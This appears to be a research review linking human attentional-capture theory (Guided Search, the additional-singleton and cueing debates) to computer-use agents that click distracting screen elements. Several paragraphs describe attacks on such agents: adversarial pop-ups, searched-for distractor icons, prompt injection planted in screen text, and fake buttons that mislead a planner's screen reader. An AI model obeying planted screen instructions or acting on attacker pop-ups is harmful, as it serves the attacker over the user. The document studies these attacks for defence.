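# Does attentional capture explain why computer-use agents are diverted by what is on the screen?

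## How computer-use agents read a screen and what counts as being diverted

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, much as a person does. It receives a goal in ordinary language and a picture of the screen, and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. The model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands for the mouse and keyboard.

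Screens often show things unrelated to the task, and agents sometimes act on them. Suppose a user asks an agent to put an iPhone 11 in a shopping cart, and a box opens over the shop's page offering a deal on a Samsung phone, with a button to add that phone to the cart. The agent should close the box. If it presses the button, it is acting on the offer instead of the user's request. This example comes from a test set of harmless distractions that Ma, Wang and colleagues built for *Caution for the Environment* (2024). All ten models they tested chose the distracting element on some items.

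An agent might press that button for several reasons. One is attentional capture, which psychologists define as the involuntary selection of an item that the viewer is not looking for. For example, people searching a scene sometimes look at a bright or moving object that they have no interest in. The box is large and sits on top of everything else, so it may capture the agent as a flashing banner captures a person. The agent may also press the button because the box shows the phone and cart button it is looking for, or because the box's text invites the reader to click. A wrong click is equally consistent with all three explanations, so counting wrong clicks cannot decide between them.

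Newer models still solve fewer tasks when something interrupts them. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, gave 16 models a set of phone tasks and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 74.2% of the tasks undisturbed and 64.8% when unexpected windows, alerts or app switches interrupted it. Human annotators solved 94.1% in both conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 and found that they lost between 13.8% and 78.6% of their clean-screen successes when everyday interface noise was present. That noise includes slow loading and misbehaving controls as well as things that might catch the eye, so diversion can explain only part of the loss.

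### One step of the loop

An agent works in a cycle. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Android phones. The software around the model captures a screenshot and a file describing the layout, and the model returns a command, such as a tap or some text to type. The phone carries out the command, and after a short pause for the screen to settle, the software captures the new state. The model computes an action $a_t$ from the current screen $s_t$ and the goal $g$, and the action produces the next screen $s_{t+1}$. Many agents also write a few sentences of reasoning before each command.

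The model's image encoder first cuts the screenshot into small square patches and turns them into tokens. A token is the unit in which the model handles its input, a list of numbers representing a piece of a word or a piece of an image. With patches 32 pixels wide, for instance, a screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels becomes 40 × 25 = 1,000 image tokens. A close button 16 pixels wide has a quarter of the area of one patch, so it makes up very little of the input. The model then processes the image tokens and the tokens of the user's goal together, as a single sequence.

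A computer-use agent outputs text. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training, in which the model learns to write the coordinates of the target's centre token by token, like any other string. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) gives click positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, which the surrounding software rescales to the real screen. On a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, the output (500, 250) becomes a click at pixel (640, 200). The agent's other commands include double clicks, drags, key combinations, typing, scrolling and waiting.

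Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command, click(x, y), could log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at those coordinates. When a program calls a function named "send email", the name at least indicates the intended action. To work out the purpose of a click, an observer has to use the screen and whatever reasoning the agent wrote down.

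### Inputs other than pixels

Some agents receive more than a screenshot. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) lists three usual kinds of input: the screenshot, the accessibility tree, and a screenshot with marks on it. An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the elements on the screen, which the operating system or browser generates for assistive technologies such as screen readers. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes each node in the tree as holding information about one element. The node for a button might give its role, name and current value.

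With marks, software draws an identifier, usually a number, on every element the agent could click, and the model outputs that identifier instead of a coordinate. The marked picture often comes with a text list describing the elements. In a sample from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of office tasks, entry 9 is a button for three notifications and entry 12 is a tab called "Home".

An agent's input matters for any theory of diversion. An agent that works only from a bare list of roles and names cannot be diverted by a distractor's brightness, because the list has no colour or motion. An agent given both the picture and the list receives a distractor's words twice. An agent that answers with a mark's number cannot click in the gap between two buttons, which rules out one kind of error. A result from a marked screen therefore does not automatically apply to an agent that sees only pixels.

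Computer-use agents now commonly read the screen from screenshots alone. *Tactile* (2026) calls screenshot-first control the dominant design for many agents, and adds that real applications often expose accessibility trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. *OS-Omni* supports accessibility trees but uses only screenshots in its main tests.

### Self-attention, and a warning about the word

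The processing in the middle happens in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation is self-attention, by which each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Every token $i$ produces three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the query of one token with the keys of the others and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

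$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. In models that generate text, a token usually draws only on itself and earlier tokens. If the image comes first in the sequence, the token for "cart" in the user's goal can give a high weight to the patches that show a cart button and take in information about them. A model repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many "heads" that compute their own weights in parallel.

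Self-attention is not the same thing as attention in people. In psychology, attention means selection by a system that cannot fully process everything at once, so attending to one thing comes at the expense of the rest. A transformer processes every patch in every layer, whatever the attention weights are. The weights do compete, since they must add up to one, but the model computes many sets of them in parallel, and no single set determines where the agent clicks. To get one score for how strongly a model preferred each region of the screen, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra set of weights to combine the attention scores from all layers and heads. Models may still behave as if something captured them, but the shared word is not evidence either way, so this has to be tested by experiment.

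### Four outcomes that one number can hide

Studies often report a single figure, such as the drop in task success, and that figure can lump together four different events.

The agent may click a distractor, as with the Samsung phone. But wrong clicks on other elements are common even when nobody has added anything to the screen. Zhang and colleagues collected 161,640 predicted clicks from ten models on ordinary screenshots. Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks landed on another interface element and the rest on background. Random clicks would have hit an element about 23% to 39% of the time. The models also often made the same mistakes. When at least two of them got an item wrong, two or more had picked the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. An experiment on distractors therefore has to show an effect beyond these ordinary errors.

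The agent may obey text on the screen that recommends or demands an action. It can do so without clicking the element that contains the text. For example, it might read a chat message and then open the menu the message recommends. But when the text asks for a click on its own box, obeying the text means clicking the box. To separate the effect of the words from that of the box's appearance, an experimenter has to change the words and keep the appearance, or the reverse.

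The agent may miss the target without choosing the distractor. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, changed settings such as font size and screen orientation. With no distractor involved, agents often clicked where the target would have been in the usual layout, then tried the same spot again. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) asked models to pick between two candidate elements by their position, and on real desktop screenshots 96.2% of the predictions fell outside both. (This is compatible with the *ConClick* figures, since a click on any third element also falls outside both candidates.) In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), an agent had to select a filter option on a page that a dialog was blocking. It clicked the option anyway, and its written reasoning did not mention the dialog. The dialog made the click fail, but the agent had overlooked it, which is close to the opposite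 of capture.

An agent may also fail to produce any valid action. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), where agents do data-science work on a desktop, each step must produce either executable commands or one of the control words WAIT, FAIL and DONE, because the software running the agent can't use anything else. Gan and colleagues' taxonomy has one category for clicks that miss the intended element and another for confusing a click with a long press or calling a tool that does not exist. Ma and colleagues class both misplaced clicks and unusable output as "invalid". One model in their pop-up tests had a distraction rate of only 2%, but this is weak evidence of focus because 91% of its actions were invalid.

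An action counts as a diversion if it serves an element on the screen instead of the user's goal, or if it misses its target because of such an element. The stale clicks in *AndroidReality* do not meet this definition. The click through the dialog is a diversion, although it is evidence against attentional capture as the cause.

Interruptions can also cause failures that checking a single step would miss. Liu and colleagues found that some agents dismissed a pop-up correctly but then failed to finish a task they had completed without the pop-up, apparently because they resumed the wrong part of it or stopped early.

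### Harmless clutter, planted content and attack success

Much of what gets in an agent's way is there for ordinary reasons. Chen and colleagues interrupted their agents with familiar phone notices such as permission requests, low-battery warnings and update prompts. Planted content may be identical to these, pixel for pixel, but it differs in intention because somebody put it there to change what the agent does.

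An attacker can try many versions of a distraction and keep the one that works, which affects how to read the evidence. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added individually harmless icons to screenshots. Icons chosen by a deliberate search made the most robust models miss 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as icons from a random procedure. A failure rate from such a search measures how badly an agent can fail under attack, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

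Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Some authors use the term more loosely for any malicious content that takes over an agent's behaviour, but the narrow sense is more useful here because it distinguishes planted instructions from images that fool the agent. Foerster and colleagues show that blocking the instructions does not stop the agent from being fooled. In their design, a planner writes the whole plan, with all its branches, before it receives anything from the screen, so planted text cannot add new commands. A fake button can still mislead the separate model that looks at the screen and send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan.

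The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of trials or steps in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but its definition varies between papers. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) report how often the agent clicked a pop-up, out of all the steps at which one was on the screen. Their software ignored those clicks and let the task continue, so one agent that kept clicking could add many successes to the total. Yang and colleagues report the share of test items on which the attack succeeded. They count an item as a success if any round of the search makes the model click outside the correct element, even if the click lands on nothing, and they report clicks on the added icons separately. The same rate would therefore describe quite different behaviour under the two definitions, and only clicks on the added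 element itself are direct evidence of whether that element attracted the agent.

Three things could have caused the click on the Samsung button. The model may have selected the box regardless of the goal because the box differed so strongly from its surroundings in basic features such as size and colour (salience). It may have mistaken the phone and cart button in the box for the ones the user wanted (resemblance to the task). Or it may have followed the box's written instruction to click (obedience to text).

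## Guided Search: how conspicuousness and goals jointly direct human search

The idea of attentional capture comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Guided Search is a theory of how they find it. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision scientist at Harvard Medical School, published the first version with two colleagues in 1989 and version 6.0 in 2021. In every version, both salience and the viewer's goals help direct attention, so the theory can be used to work out when a bright banner should draw a person's attention before the button they are looking for.

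Guided Search starts from the fact that people see something everywhere in a scene but can recognise only a few objects at a time. Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) estimate that people can attend to perhaps 20 to 50 items per second. A city street might contain 1,000 objects, counting every window, tyre and door handle, so checking them all for a street sign would take 20 to 50 seconds. People usually find the sign much faster, so they must be skipping most of the objects. Wolfe uses the term "guidance" for whatever lets them do this.

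### Feature search, conjunction search and the search slope

Most of the evidence comes from a simple kind of experiment. People look at a display that may or may not contain a target and report as fast as they can whether it does. The experimenter varies the number of items, $N$, and fits a straight line to the response times:

$$RT(N)=a+bN$$

Here $a$ is the time that doesn't depend on the number of items, such as the time to press the key. The search slope $b$ is the extra time for each added item.

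In a feature search, the target differs from everything else in one basic feature, such as colour. In Wolfe (2020), each additional item adds only about 1 millisecond to the time it takes to find a red one, an effect called pop-out. Finding a letter T among other letters is harder, and each additional letter adds about 20 milliseconds. If people know that the T is green, each additional letter adds only 7 milliseconds.

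In a conjunction search, the target shares each of its features with some of the distractors and only the combination is unique, as with a red vertical bar among red horizontal bars and green vertical ones. According to Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's feature integration theory (1980), people register single features everywhere at once but have to attend to an object to combine its features. The theory therefore predicted that people would check the items in a conjunction search one by one. Experiments in the 1980s often found that people searched faster than that would allow.

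Wolfe (2021), in *Guided Search 6.0*, explains the result with a search for a digital 2 among digital 5s, which takes about 43 milliseconds per item when the 2 is present. If half the items are purple and people know that the 2 is purple, they only have to search the purple items, so the time per displayed item should halve. In the same way, people looking for the red vertical bar can use its colour to rule out every green one.

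A slope is an indirect measure of guidance. Wolfe and Horowitz point out that lowering the contrast of a whole display also makes the slope steeper, because each item then takes longer to reject. Liesefeld and Müller (2019) list other influences in *A theoretical attempt to revive the serial/parallel-search dichotomy*, including how many items people process together, how well they remember where they have looked and how soon they give up. They conclude that slopes cannot show whether people check items one at a time or in parallel. Kristjánsson (2016) reports in *The Slopes Remain the Same* that slopes also depend on how people give their response. The most convincing evidence of guidance is therefore a comparison like the one with the purple 2, where the shapes stay the same and only the share of items worth checking changes.

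### From 1989 to version 6.0

The 1989 version of Guided Search kept Treisman's two stages. An early stage registers basic features across the whole scene, and a later one recognises the objects that attention selects. Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel proposed that the early stage guides the later one. They replaced Treisman's two kinds of search with a continuum, based on how good that guidance is. At one end is pop-out, where attention goes to the target first every time. At the other is a search for a 2 among 5s, which gets no guidance because both digits consist of the same lines. Conjunction searches fall in between.

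In Guided Search 2.0 (1994), the visual system combines bottom-up and top-down signals in a priority map, and attention goes to the highest peak. If the item there is a distractor, the system suppresses that location and attention moves to the next highest peak, so people never check an item twice. Horowitz and Wolfe tested this assumption in 1998 by moving every item to a new place every 100 milliseconds, which makes it impossible to keep track of the rejected ones. People still found the target as efficiently as when the items stayed still. Guided Search 6.0 assumes that people remember only about four to six rejected distractors.

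Version 3.0 (1996) tried to include eye movements, and Wolfe now calls it "something of a dead end". Wolfe's *Guided Search 4.0* (2007) allowed several items to be in the recognition stage at once and let random noise keep changing the map during a search. Version 5.0 appeared only as a conference talk. Version 6.0 keeps the map from 1994 but feeds more kinds of information into it.

### How a search runs in version 6.0

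Suppose a shopper is looking for the orange checkout button on a web page. The shopper's visual system registers basic features across the whole page at once, along with the general layout. Wolfe and Horowitz think about two dozen features guide attention, and they list colour, motion, orientation and size as those that undoubtedly do. Guidance uses only coarse versions of these features. People can detect a line that tilts half a degree from vertical, but a line has to differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees before the tilt attracts attention. An object's category and the viewer's own name probably do not guide attention. An orange "Subscribe" button could therefore attract the shopper's attention with its colour before the shopper reads the word on it.

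Five sources of guidance then feed the priority map. Bottom-up guidance comes from salience, which version 4.0 computes by comparing each item with all the others:

$$B_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\max_k\,[c_k(i)-c_k(j)]}{d_{ij}}$$

Each $c_k$ is the response of a broad detector, such as one for "red" or "steep", and $d_{ij}$ depends on the distance between items $i$ and $j$. The formula takes the largest difference between the two items on any detector and gives near neighbours more influence than distant ones. An orange button gets a high value among grey buttons but a low one on a page full of orange. Brightness therefore makes a banner salient only if the things around it are duller.

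Top-down guidance raises the priority of items that share basic features with the target, so everything orange on the page gains priority. History is the effect of recent searches, such as finding a red target faster if the previous target was also red. Reward has a similar effect, since a colour that has earned people money or points attracts more attention afterwards. People also use scene structure to decide where to look. They look for a sheep on the grass and a toothbrush near the sink, and the shopper may expect the checkout button to be near the total price. Wolfe's main point is that several sources combine, and he does not insist that there are exactly five.

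Attention goes to the highest point on the map and selects a new item about 20 times a second. These shifts happen without eye movements, so nobody can observe them directly, and researchers infer the rate from how search time grows with the number of items. If each added item lengthens the search by 30 milliseconds and people check half the items on average before reaching the target, each check takes about 60 milliseconds, or 17 items per second. Recordings from monkeys suggest a similar rate, with attention shifting about every 40 milliseconds.

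Recognising an object takes longer than that, at least 150 milliseconds, so new items must enter before the earlier ones are finished. Wolfe compares the process to a carwash, where cars go in one at a time but several are inside at once. In his computer simulation, a new item enters every 50 milliseconds and takes about 200 to identify, so about four are being processed at once. The visual system compares each item with a detailed memory of the target until there is enough evidence to accept or reject it. This memory is separate from the rough description that guides attention. "Orange and wide" may be enough to steer the shopper's attention, but telling the checkout button from another orange one requires the detailed memory.

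A separate quitting signal builds up during the search, and the person gives up if it reaches a threshold before they find the target. The threshold is higher for fuller displays, and it also changes with experience. It falls slightly each time the person correctly decides that the target is absent and rises a lot after a miss. When half the trials contain a target and the simulation is set to miss 8% of targets, each rise is 12.5 times as large as each fall, so the rises and falls cancel out at about that miss rate.

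The simulation reproduces several known results, including that response times grow with the number of items and that people miss more targets when targets are rare. It leaves out the priority map, because building the whole map would also have required models of early vision and scene understanding. Wolfe instead simulated an unguided search, like the one for a T among Ls. The simulation therefore supports the account of recognition and quitting, but it does not test how the five sources combine or how much each one counts.

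Some evidence for the priority map comes from brain recordings. In *Guided visual search is associated with target boosting and distractor suppression* (2025), people looked for a cyan or yellow T among 16 or 32 letters, and in some blocks they knew its colour in advance. When they did, early visual areas responded more strongly to the target's colour and less strongly to the other colour, starting after about 200 milliseconds. A goal-driven priority map should produce this pattern, though the recordings do not show where in the brain the map is.

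### Do people search item by item?

Hulleman and Olivers (2017) argue in *On the brink* that Guided Search has the wrong basic unit, and that psychologists should explain search in terms of eye fixations instead of items. In their model, the viewer processes everything in the region around each fixation in parallel, then moves their eyes. The region is smaller when the target is hard to tell from the distractors, because vision is less sharp away from the point of gaze. Hard searches therefore need more fixations and have steeper slopes. The model can produce both steep and shallow slopes without attention moving from one item to the next.

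Wolfe (2017), in *I am not dead yet!*, replies that a theory can do without items only in artificial laboratory tasks, because in ordinary life people search to find a particular item. The shopper would gain little from learning that the checkout button is somewhere in the left half of the page. Moran, Liesefeld and colleagues (2017), in *An appeal against the item's death sentence*, add that an item-based model can account for the data that Hulleman and Olivers used against items. Eimer, in *Why the item will remain the unit of attentional selection*, cites brain studies in which attention favours several items in parallel while still picking out individual ones.

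The evidence since then favours a compromise. *Guided Search 6.0* accepts that what people can see around the point of gaze limits a search. *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* (2026) used displays in which people could get most of the information they needed in fewer than three fixations. Response times rose with the number of items, and so did the difficulty of landing on the target with the first eye movement. If only fixations mattered, the number of items should have made little difference. The paper suggests combining the two views, so that the eyes sample one region at a time and the items within it determine what happens next.

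Rosenholtz makes the broader criticism, in *Visual Attention in Crisis*, that experiments thought to measure attention may have measured peripheral vision instead. Away from the point of gaze, nearby shapes interfere with each other, which is why a word in the corner of the eye can look like a jumble of letters. Rosenholtz argues that this crowding explains why feature searches are easy and conjunction searches are hard. Wolfe agrees that crowding limits guidance but does not accept that it accounts for most of the differences between searches. If Rosenholtz is right, the human results are a poor guide to an agent that has no blurred periphery because it receives the whole screenshot at one resolution.

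None of these critics denies that both the display and the viewer's goals affect where people look. Liesefeld and Müller also note that nobody can explain pop-out without some parallel processing of the whole display, so a model based on fixations may still need such a stage early on. On either view, then, we still have to ask how much weight salience gets.

### Priority as a weighted sum

With only salience and goals included, the priority of item $i$ is

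$$P_i=w_B B_i+w_T T_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $B_i$ is the item's bottom-up value, $T_i$ is how well it matches the goal, $w_B$ and $w_T$ are the weights, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The values below are invented for illustration. They describe a page with a target button, a bright banner and a look-alike button, and the totals leave out the noise.

| Item | Bottom-up value | Top-down value | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
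|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target button | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Bright banner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Look-alike button | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

If goals get a weight of 0.7 and salience gets 0.3, the target's total is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62, and attention goes there first. The banner comes last, even though it is by far the most conspicuous thing on the page. If the salience weight rises and the two weights still add up to one, the banner overtakes the look-alike at a salience weight of about 0.42 and the target at 0.5. Below 0.42, the look-alike is the target's closest rival.

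When noise causes an error, attention is most likely to go to the target's closest rival, because a small gap is easier to reverse than a large one. Suppose the noise on each item is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the look-alike would then outrank the target about 16% of the time and the banner only about 2%. A viewer guided mainly by goals would still make mistakes, mostly by attending to items that resemble the target.

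People change the weights deliberately, for example when they decide to look for something orange, and the strength of salience also changes during a search. Wolfe and Horowitz report that salience alone predicts only modestly where people look. Someone looking for a cat in a bedroom would waste time checking every shiny, colourful object first. Salience can be a poor predictor even when people have no instructions, perhaps because they set their own tasks.

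### Why salience guidance is not yet capture

Guided Search includes bottom-up guidance but does not require attention to go first to the most salient item. Wolfe explains in version 4.0 that if the bottom-up weight can fall to zero, people can ignore a conspicuous distractor completely. If it cannot, capture against the searcher's wishes remains possible. Version 4.0 keeps the weight above zero, which makes capture possible but not inevitable. In the example, the weight is 0.3 and the banner still comes last. In *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions for research on distraction, the highest point on the map likewise depends on the relative strength of salience, goals, history and scene at that moment.

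"Stimulus-driven capture" is the further claim that a sufficiently conspicuous object gets attention first, whatever the person is looking for. Its best-known defender is the psychologist Jan Theeuwes, and it has its own line of experiments, which *35+ years of the additional singleton task* (2026) traces back to studies from 1991 and 1992. Guided Search could accommodate those experiments whether or not they support capture, by changing a weight, so evidence for Guided Search is not evidence for capture.

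Wolfe's own view lies in between. He accepts that a conspicuous singleton attracts attention, and that salience can cause capture early in a search. For example, when people look for orange squares, a few blue ones that stand out from their neighbours draw their attention, although blue is easy to reject. But he cites evidence that the effect of salience is strong and brief, which may be why people do not get stuck on the brightest spot in a picture. He agrees with Dominique Lamy and colleagues that "attention capture" may be a misnomer. On their view, a conspicuous object produces a bump on the priority map, and in many capture experiments that bump happens to be the highest. In *Visual Search*, Wolfe (2025) still lists when and why capture occurs among the field's open questions.

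*Guided Search 6.0* also mentions the kind of distraction that affects computer-use agents. Wolfe calls it obvious that people can search "without becoming stuck on some salient pop-up ad". He presents this as common experience and cites no experiment. Because his claim is about getting stuck on the ad, it would still hold if people first glanced at it involuntarily.

In Guided Search, attending to the wrong item need not lead to choosing it. A selected item goes on to recognition, where the visual system compares it with the detailed memory of the target. A banner that draws the shopper's attention will usually fail that comparison because it looks nothing like the checkout button, and the shopper moves on after losing a fraction of a second. To press the banner, the shopper would also have to mistake it for the target or decide to do something else. A look-alike button is more likely to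 pass the comparison, so the theory gives more reason to expect wrong clicks from resemblance than from salience alone.

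## When conspicuous objects capture human attention, and why task-relevant ones interfere most

Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether a conspicuous object can capture the attention of someone looking for something else. The argument began with two experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In one, people searched more slowly when an irrelevant item had an unusual colour. In the other, conspicuous cues had no effect unless they shared a property with the target.

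### The additional-singleton experiment

In *Perceptual selectivity for color and form*, Theeuwes (1992) asked eight people to find a green circle among green squares. The five, seven or nine shapes formed a ring, and each contained a short line. People pressed one key if the circle's line was vertical and another if it was horizontal. In half of the blocks, one of the squares was red. The red square slowed people down even though they knew the target was always the green circle. Theeuwes puts delays of this kind at about 15 to 25 milliseconds.

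The red square is a singleton, meaning that it differs from every other item in the display in a basic feature. The circle is also a singleton because its shape is unique, so the red square is an additional singleton.

Response times barely rose with the number of shapes, so people were not checking the squares one by one and happening on the red one. The lines in the squares were all tilted, so the red square gave people no reason to press either key. Theeuwes concluded that the delay arose while people were finding the circle, and that their attention went to the red square first.

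Practice did not remove the effect. Another eight people each did 1,728 trials after 288 practice trials, and the red square still slowed them. The effect depended on which difference stood out more. When people looked for a green circle among red circles, a single square did not slow them. Theeuwes then made the red and green so similar that the shapes were easier to tell apart than the colours. The odd shape now slowed the search for a colour, and the odd colour no longer slowed the search for a shape. On this account, attention goes first to whatever differs most from its surroundings, and the viewer's goal influences it only afterwards.

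A delay does not prove that attention moved to the red square. Hickey, McDonald and Theeuwes (2006) describe a rival explanation, in which an extra salient item makes the display more complex and slows early processing. Attention would then reach the circle late without ever going to the red square. Brain recordings can help decide between the two explanations. When people attend to an object on one side, the opposite side of the back of the head shows a brief negative voltage, called the N2pc, roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds after the display appears. In displays like Theeuwes's, the colour singleton produces an N2pc, which suggests that people do attend to it.

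### The cueing experiment

Charles Folk, Roger Remington and James Johnston published the opposing evidence in 1992. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* (Benoni, 2018) describes their design. People had to identify a target that could appear in any of four places. The target was either the only red item among white ones or the only item on the screen. A colour cue or an onset cue appeared 150 milliseconds before the target. The colour cue had red dots around one place and white dots around the other three. The onset cue had white dots that suddenly appeared around one place while the others stayed empty.

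The cue appeared at the target's location on 25% of trials, which is chance with four locations, so people had no reason to use it. If the cue drew their attention anyway, they should have responded faster when the target appeared at the cued location than when it appeared elsewhere. They did so when a colour cue came before a colour target or an onset cue came before an onset target, but not when the cue and target were of different kinds. Both cues were conspicuous, so conspicuousness alone cannot explain why each had an effect only before a matching target.

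Folk and colleagues concluded that capture depends on what the person is looking for. Anything with the properties the person is looking for attracts attention involuntarily, so someone looking for red cannot help attending to a red cue, even a useless one.

Theeuwes originally held that the most salient item always gets the first shift of attention, while Folk and colleagues held that an item gets it only if it matches the person's settings. Both theories made an exception for people who already know where the target will be, since they can concentrate on that place and ignore the rest. *Progress toward resolving the attentional capture debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why neither side could win for so long. Researchers usually can't independently determine what settings a task induces, so they can attribute almost any capture to an unobserved setting. They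 also struggle to tell whether attention went to an object at all, because it may have gone there and left before the experiment could register it.

### Looking for anything odd

William Bacon and Howard Egeth proposed in 1994 that the red square in Theeuwes's display captures attention because it matches what people are looking for. The circle is the only odd shape, so people can find it by looking for anything odd, and the red square is odd too. Psychologists call this strategy singleton detection mode. In feature search mode, people instead look for a particular property, such as roundness.

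Bacon and Egeth tested the idea by adding several different shapes to the display. The target was no longer the only odd shape, so people had to look for the circle itself. Luck and colleagues report that this reduced or eliminated capture by the colour singleton, and that many later studies also found that capture depends on the search task.

Mixing the shapes also makes the target harder to find, and that difficulty could be the real cause. Andrew Leber and Egeth therefore trained people in feature search. Afterwards, the singleton did not capture their attention. The number of items still had no effect on their search times, so the search had not become slow and laborious. In *The Attentional Window, Search Difficulty and Search Modes*, Theeuwes (2023) replies that this result took at least 480 training trials. With that much practice, people might check items one at a time very quickly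 and move on from the singleton almost at once.

Benoni goes further and suggests that people are always on the lookout for unique things. In one experiment, 11 students searched for a K or an H among four letters. On 70% of trials, one letter stood out because it was the only one with a frame or the only one without, and its location stayed the same throughout a block. The target was no more likely to appear there than anywhere else, but students found it faster there, even on the 30% of trials when nothing stood out. Attention must have gone there before any conspicuous object could pull it. But the students may also have learned a habit from having their attention captured there many times, in which case the result is an after-effect of capture and not its cause.

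### Ignored, suppressed or quickly abandoned?

In *The Attentional Capture Debate*, Theeuwes (2023) explains the mixed-shape displays differently, arguing that people spread their attention over the whole display when the target pops out, and that the most salient item then captures it. When the target is hard to find, they narrow their attention to a smaller "attentional window" and search one group of items after another. A salient item outside the window has no effect.

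In a supporting experiment by John Jonides and Steven Yantis, people looked for a particular letter among three, five or seven. One letter was always red, but it was the target no more often than any other letter. People found the red letter no faster than the others. Artem Belopolsky and colleagues later used the same displays but had people either spread their attention or focus it on one place. The red letter captured attention only when people spread their attention.

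Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023), in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, object that a window narrow enough to keep out the singleton's colour should also keep out the other items' features. Yet in many studies that found no capture, people registered enough about the items' shapes to guide their attention to the target. Theeuwes replies that people can use colour to guide even a step-by-step search, for example by searching only the red items. Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, point out that colour singletons can fail to capture attention in an easy search and sudden onsets can capture it in a difficult one, neither of which fits the attentional window account. They think search mode matters more than difficulty.

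Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck propose a compromise, the signal suppression hypothesis, in which a salient item automatically produces a signal that would draw attention, but people can suppress that signal before attention moves. In one of their experiments, people had to look at a target of a given shape among other shapes. Their first eye movement landed on the colour singleton less often than on an average ordinary distractor, even when the movement was among the fastest, beginning after about 175 milliseconds. If people had merely failed to notice that the singleton was special, they should have looked at it as often as at the other distractors.

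*Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression* (Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer, 2025) describes a second kind of evidence for suppression. On some trials, letters flash on all the shapes and people report as many as they can. They report fewer letters from the singleton than from ordinary distractors. Gaspelin and Luck had found this only when the singleton's colour stayed the same throughout the experiment, so suppression seemed to depend on knowing which colour to avoid. Drisdelle and colleagues found that people can sometimes suppress a singleton whose colour they cannot predict.

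Both results depend on a comparison with ordinary distractors, which usually have the target's colour. This is a weakness because when people look for green, everything green gains priority, and a red singleton gets the lowest priority even if they don't suppress it. *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* (McDonald, Tay and Carson, 2025) raises this objection and cites experiments in which the letter effect disappeared when the ordinary distractors did not share the target's colour.

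McDonald and colleagues also repeated an experiment that Risa Sawaki and Luck had reported in 2010. In the original, an irrelevant colour singleton produced an early positive voltage on the opposite side of the head, which Sawaki and Luck took as a sign of suppression. McDonald and colleagues found the same voltage in 27 people, starting about 118 milliseconds after the display appeared. They then asked 27 other people to look for the singleton. These people had no reason to suppress it, so the voltage should have disappeared if it reflected suppression. For singletons in the upper half of the display, it was still there, at 0.31 microvolts compared with 0.38 when people ignored the singleton.

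The early voltage therefore seems to reflect an object's salience, whether or not the person is looking for that object. The comparison rests on only the upper half of the display, because the voltage was not measurable in the lower half. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to a larger N2pc that masked the voltage. They accept that a later positive voltage, which depends on instructions, may reflect suppression, but they argue that people can avoid distraction without suppression. The irrelevant singleton produced no N2pc, which is a problem for automatic capture as well. McDonald and colleagues think their results fit contingent capture, or a related account in which people give more weight to a whole dimension such as shape, better than either of the other theories.

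Theeuwes's remaining defence is that attention goes to the salient item but leaves so quickly that most experiments don't detect it. In the cueing experiment, for example, people have 150 milliseconds to recover from the cue before the target appears. Theeuwes cites recordings that Christiaan Klink and colleagues made from monkeys' visual cortex in 2023. The monkeys' eyes went straight to the target, but neurons responded more strongly to the salient distractor at first and less strongly only after about 150 milliseconds. The initial response never disappeared with practice, although one monkey did 34,543 trials and the other 13,815.

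These recordings show that the brain registers the distractor's salience before reducing its effect. It is less clear whether attention moved to the distractor, since a stronger response could also be the signal that Gaspelin and Luck think people suppress. Gaspelin and colleagues also found reduced letter reports when the letters appeared for less than 100 milliseconds, which leaves little time for attention to reach the singleton and leave again.

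### Where the rival camps agree

Luck, Gaspelin, Folk, Remington and Theeuwes agreed on two points in their 2021 review. Some stimuli, such as sudden onsets and colour singletons, automatically produce a priority signal that captures attention if the person has no specific attentional settings. With the right settings, people can prevent a salient singleton from capturing their attention.

The first statement contradicts the original theory of contingent capture, which held that an object captures attention only if it matches what the person is looking for. The second contradicts the original theory of automatic capture, which held that no attentional setting except location affects the first shift of attention. Researchers still disagree about how much people can suppress a colour or shape in advance. Theeuwes's revised position is that they can do so to some extent, but not enough to overcome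 moderate or high salience.

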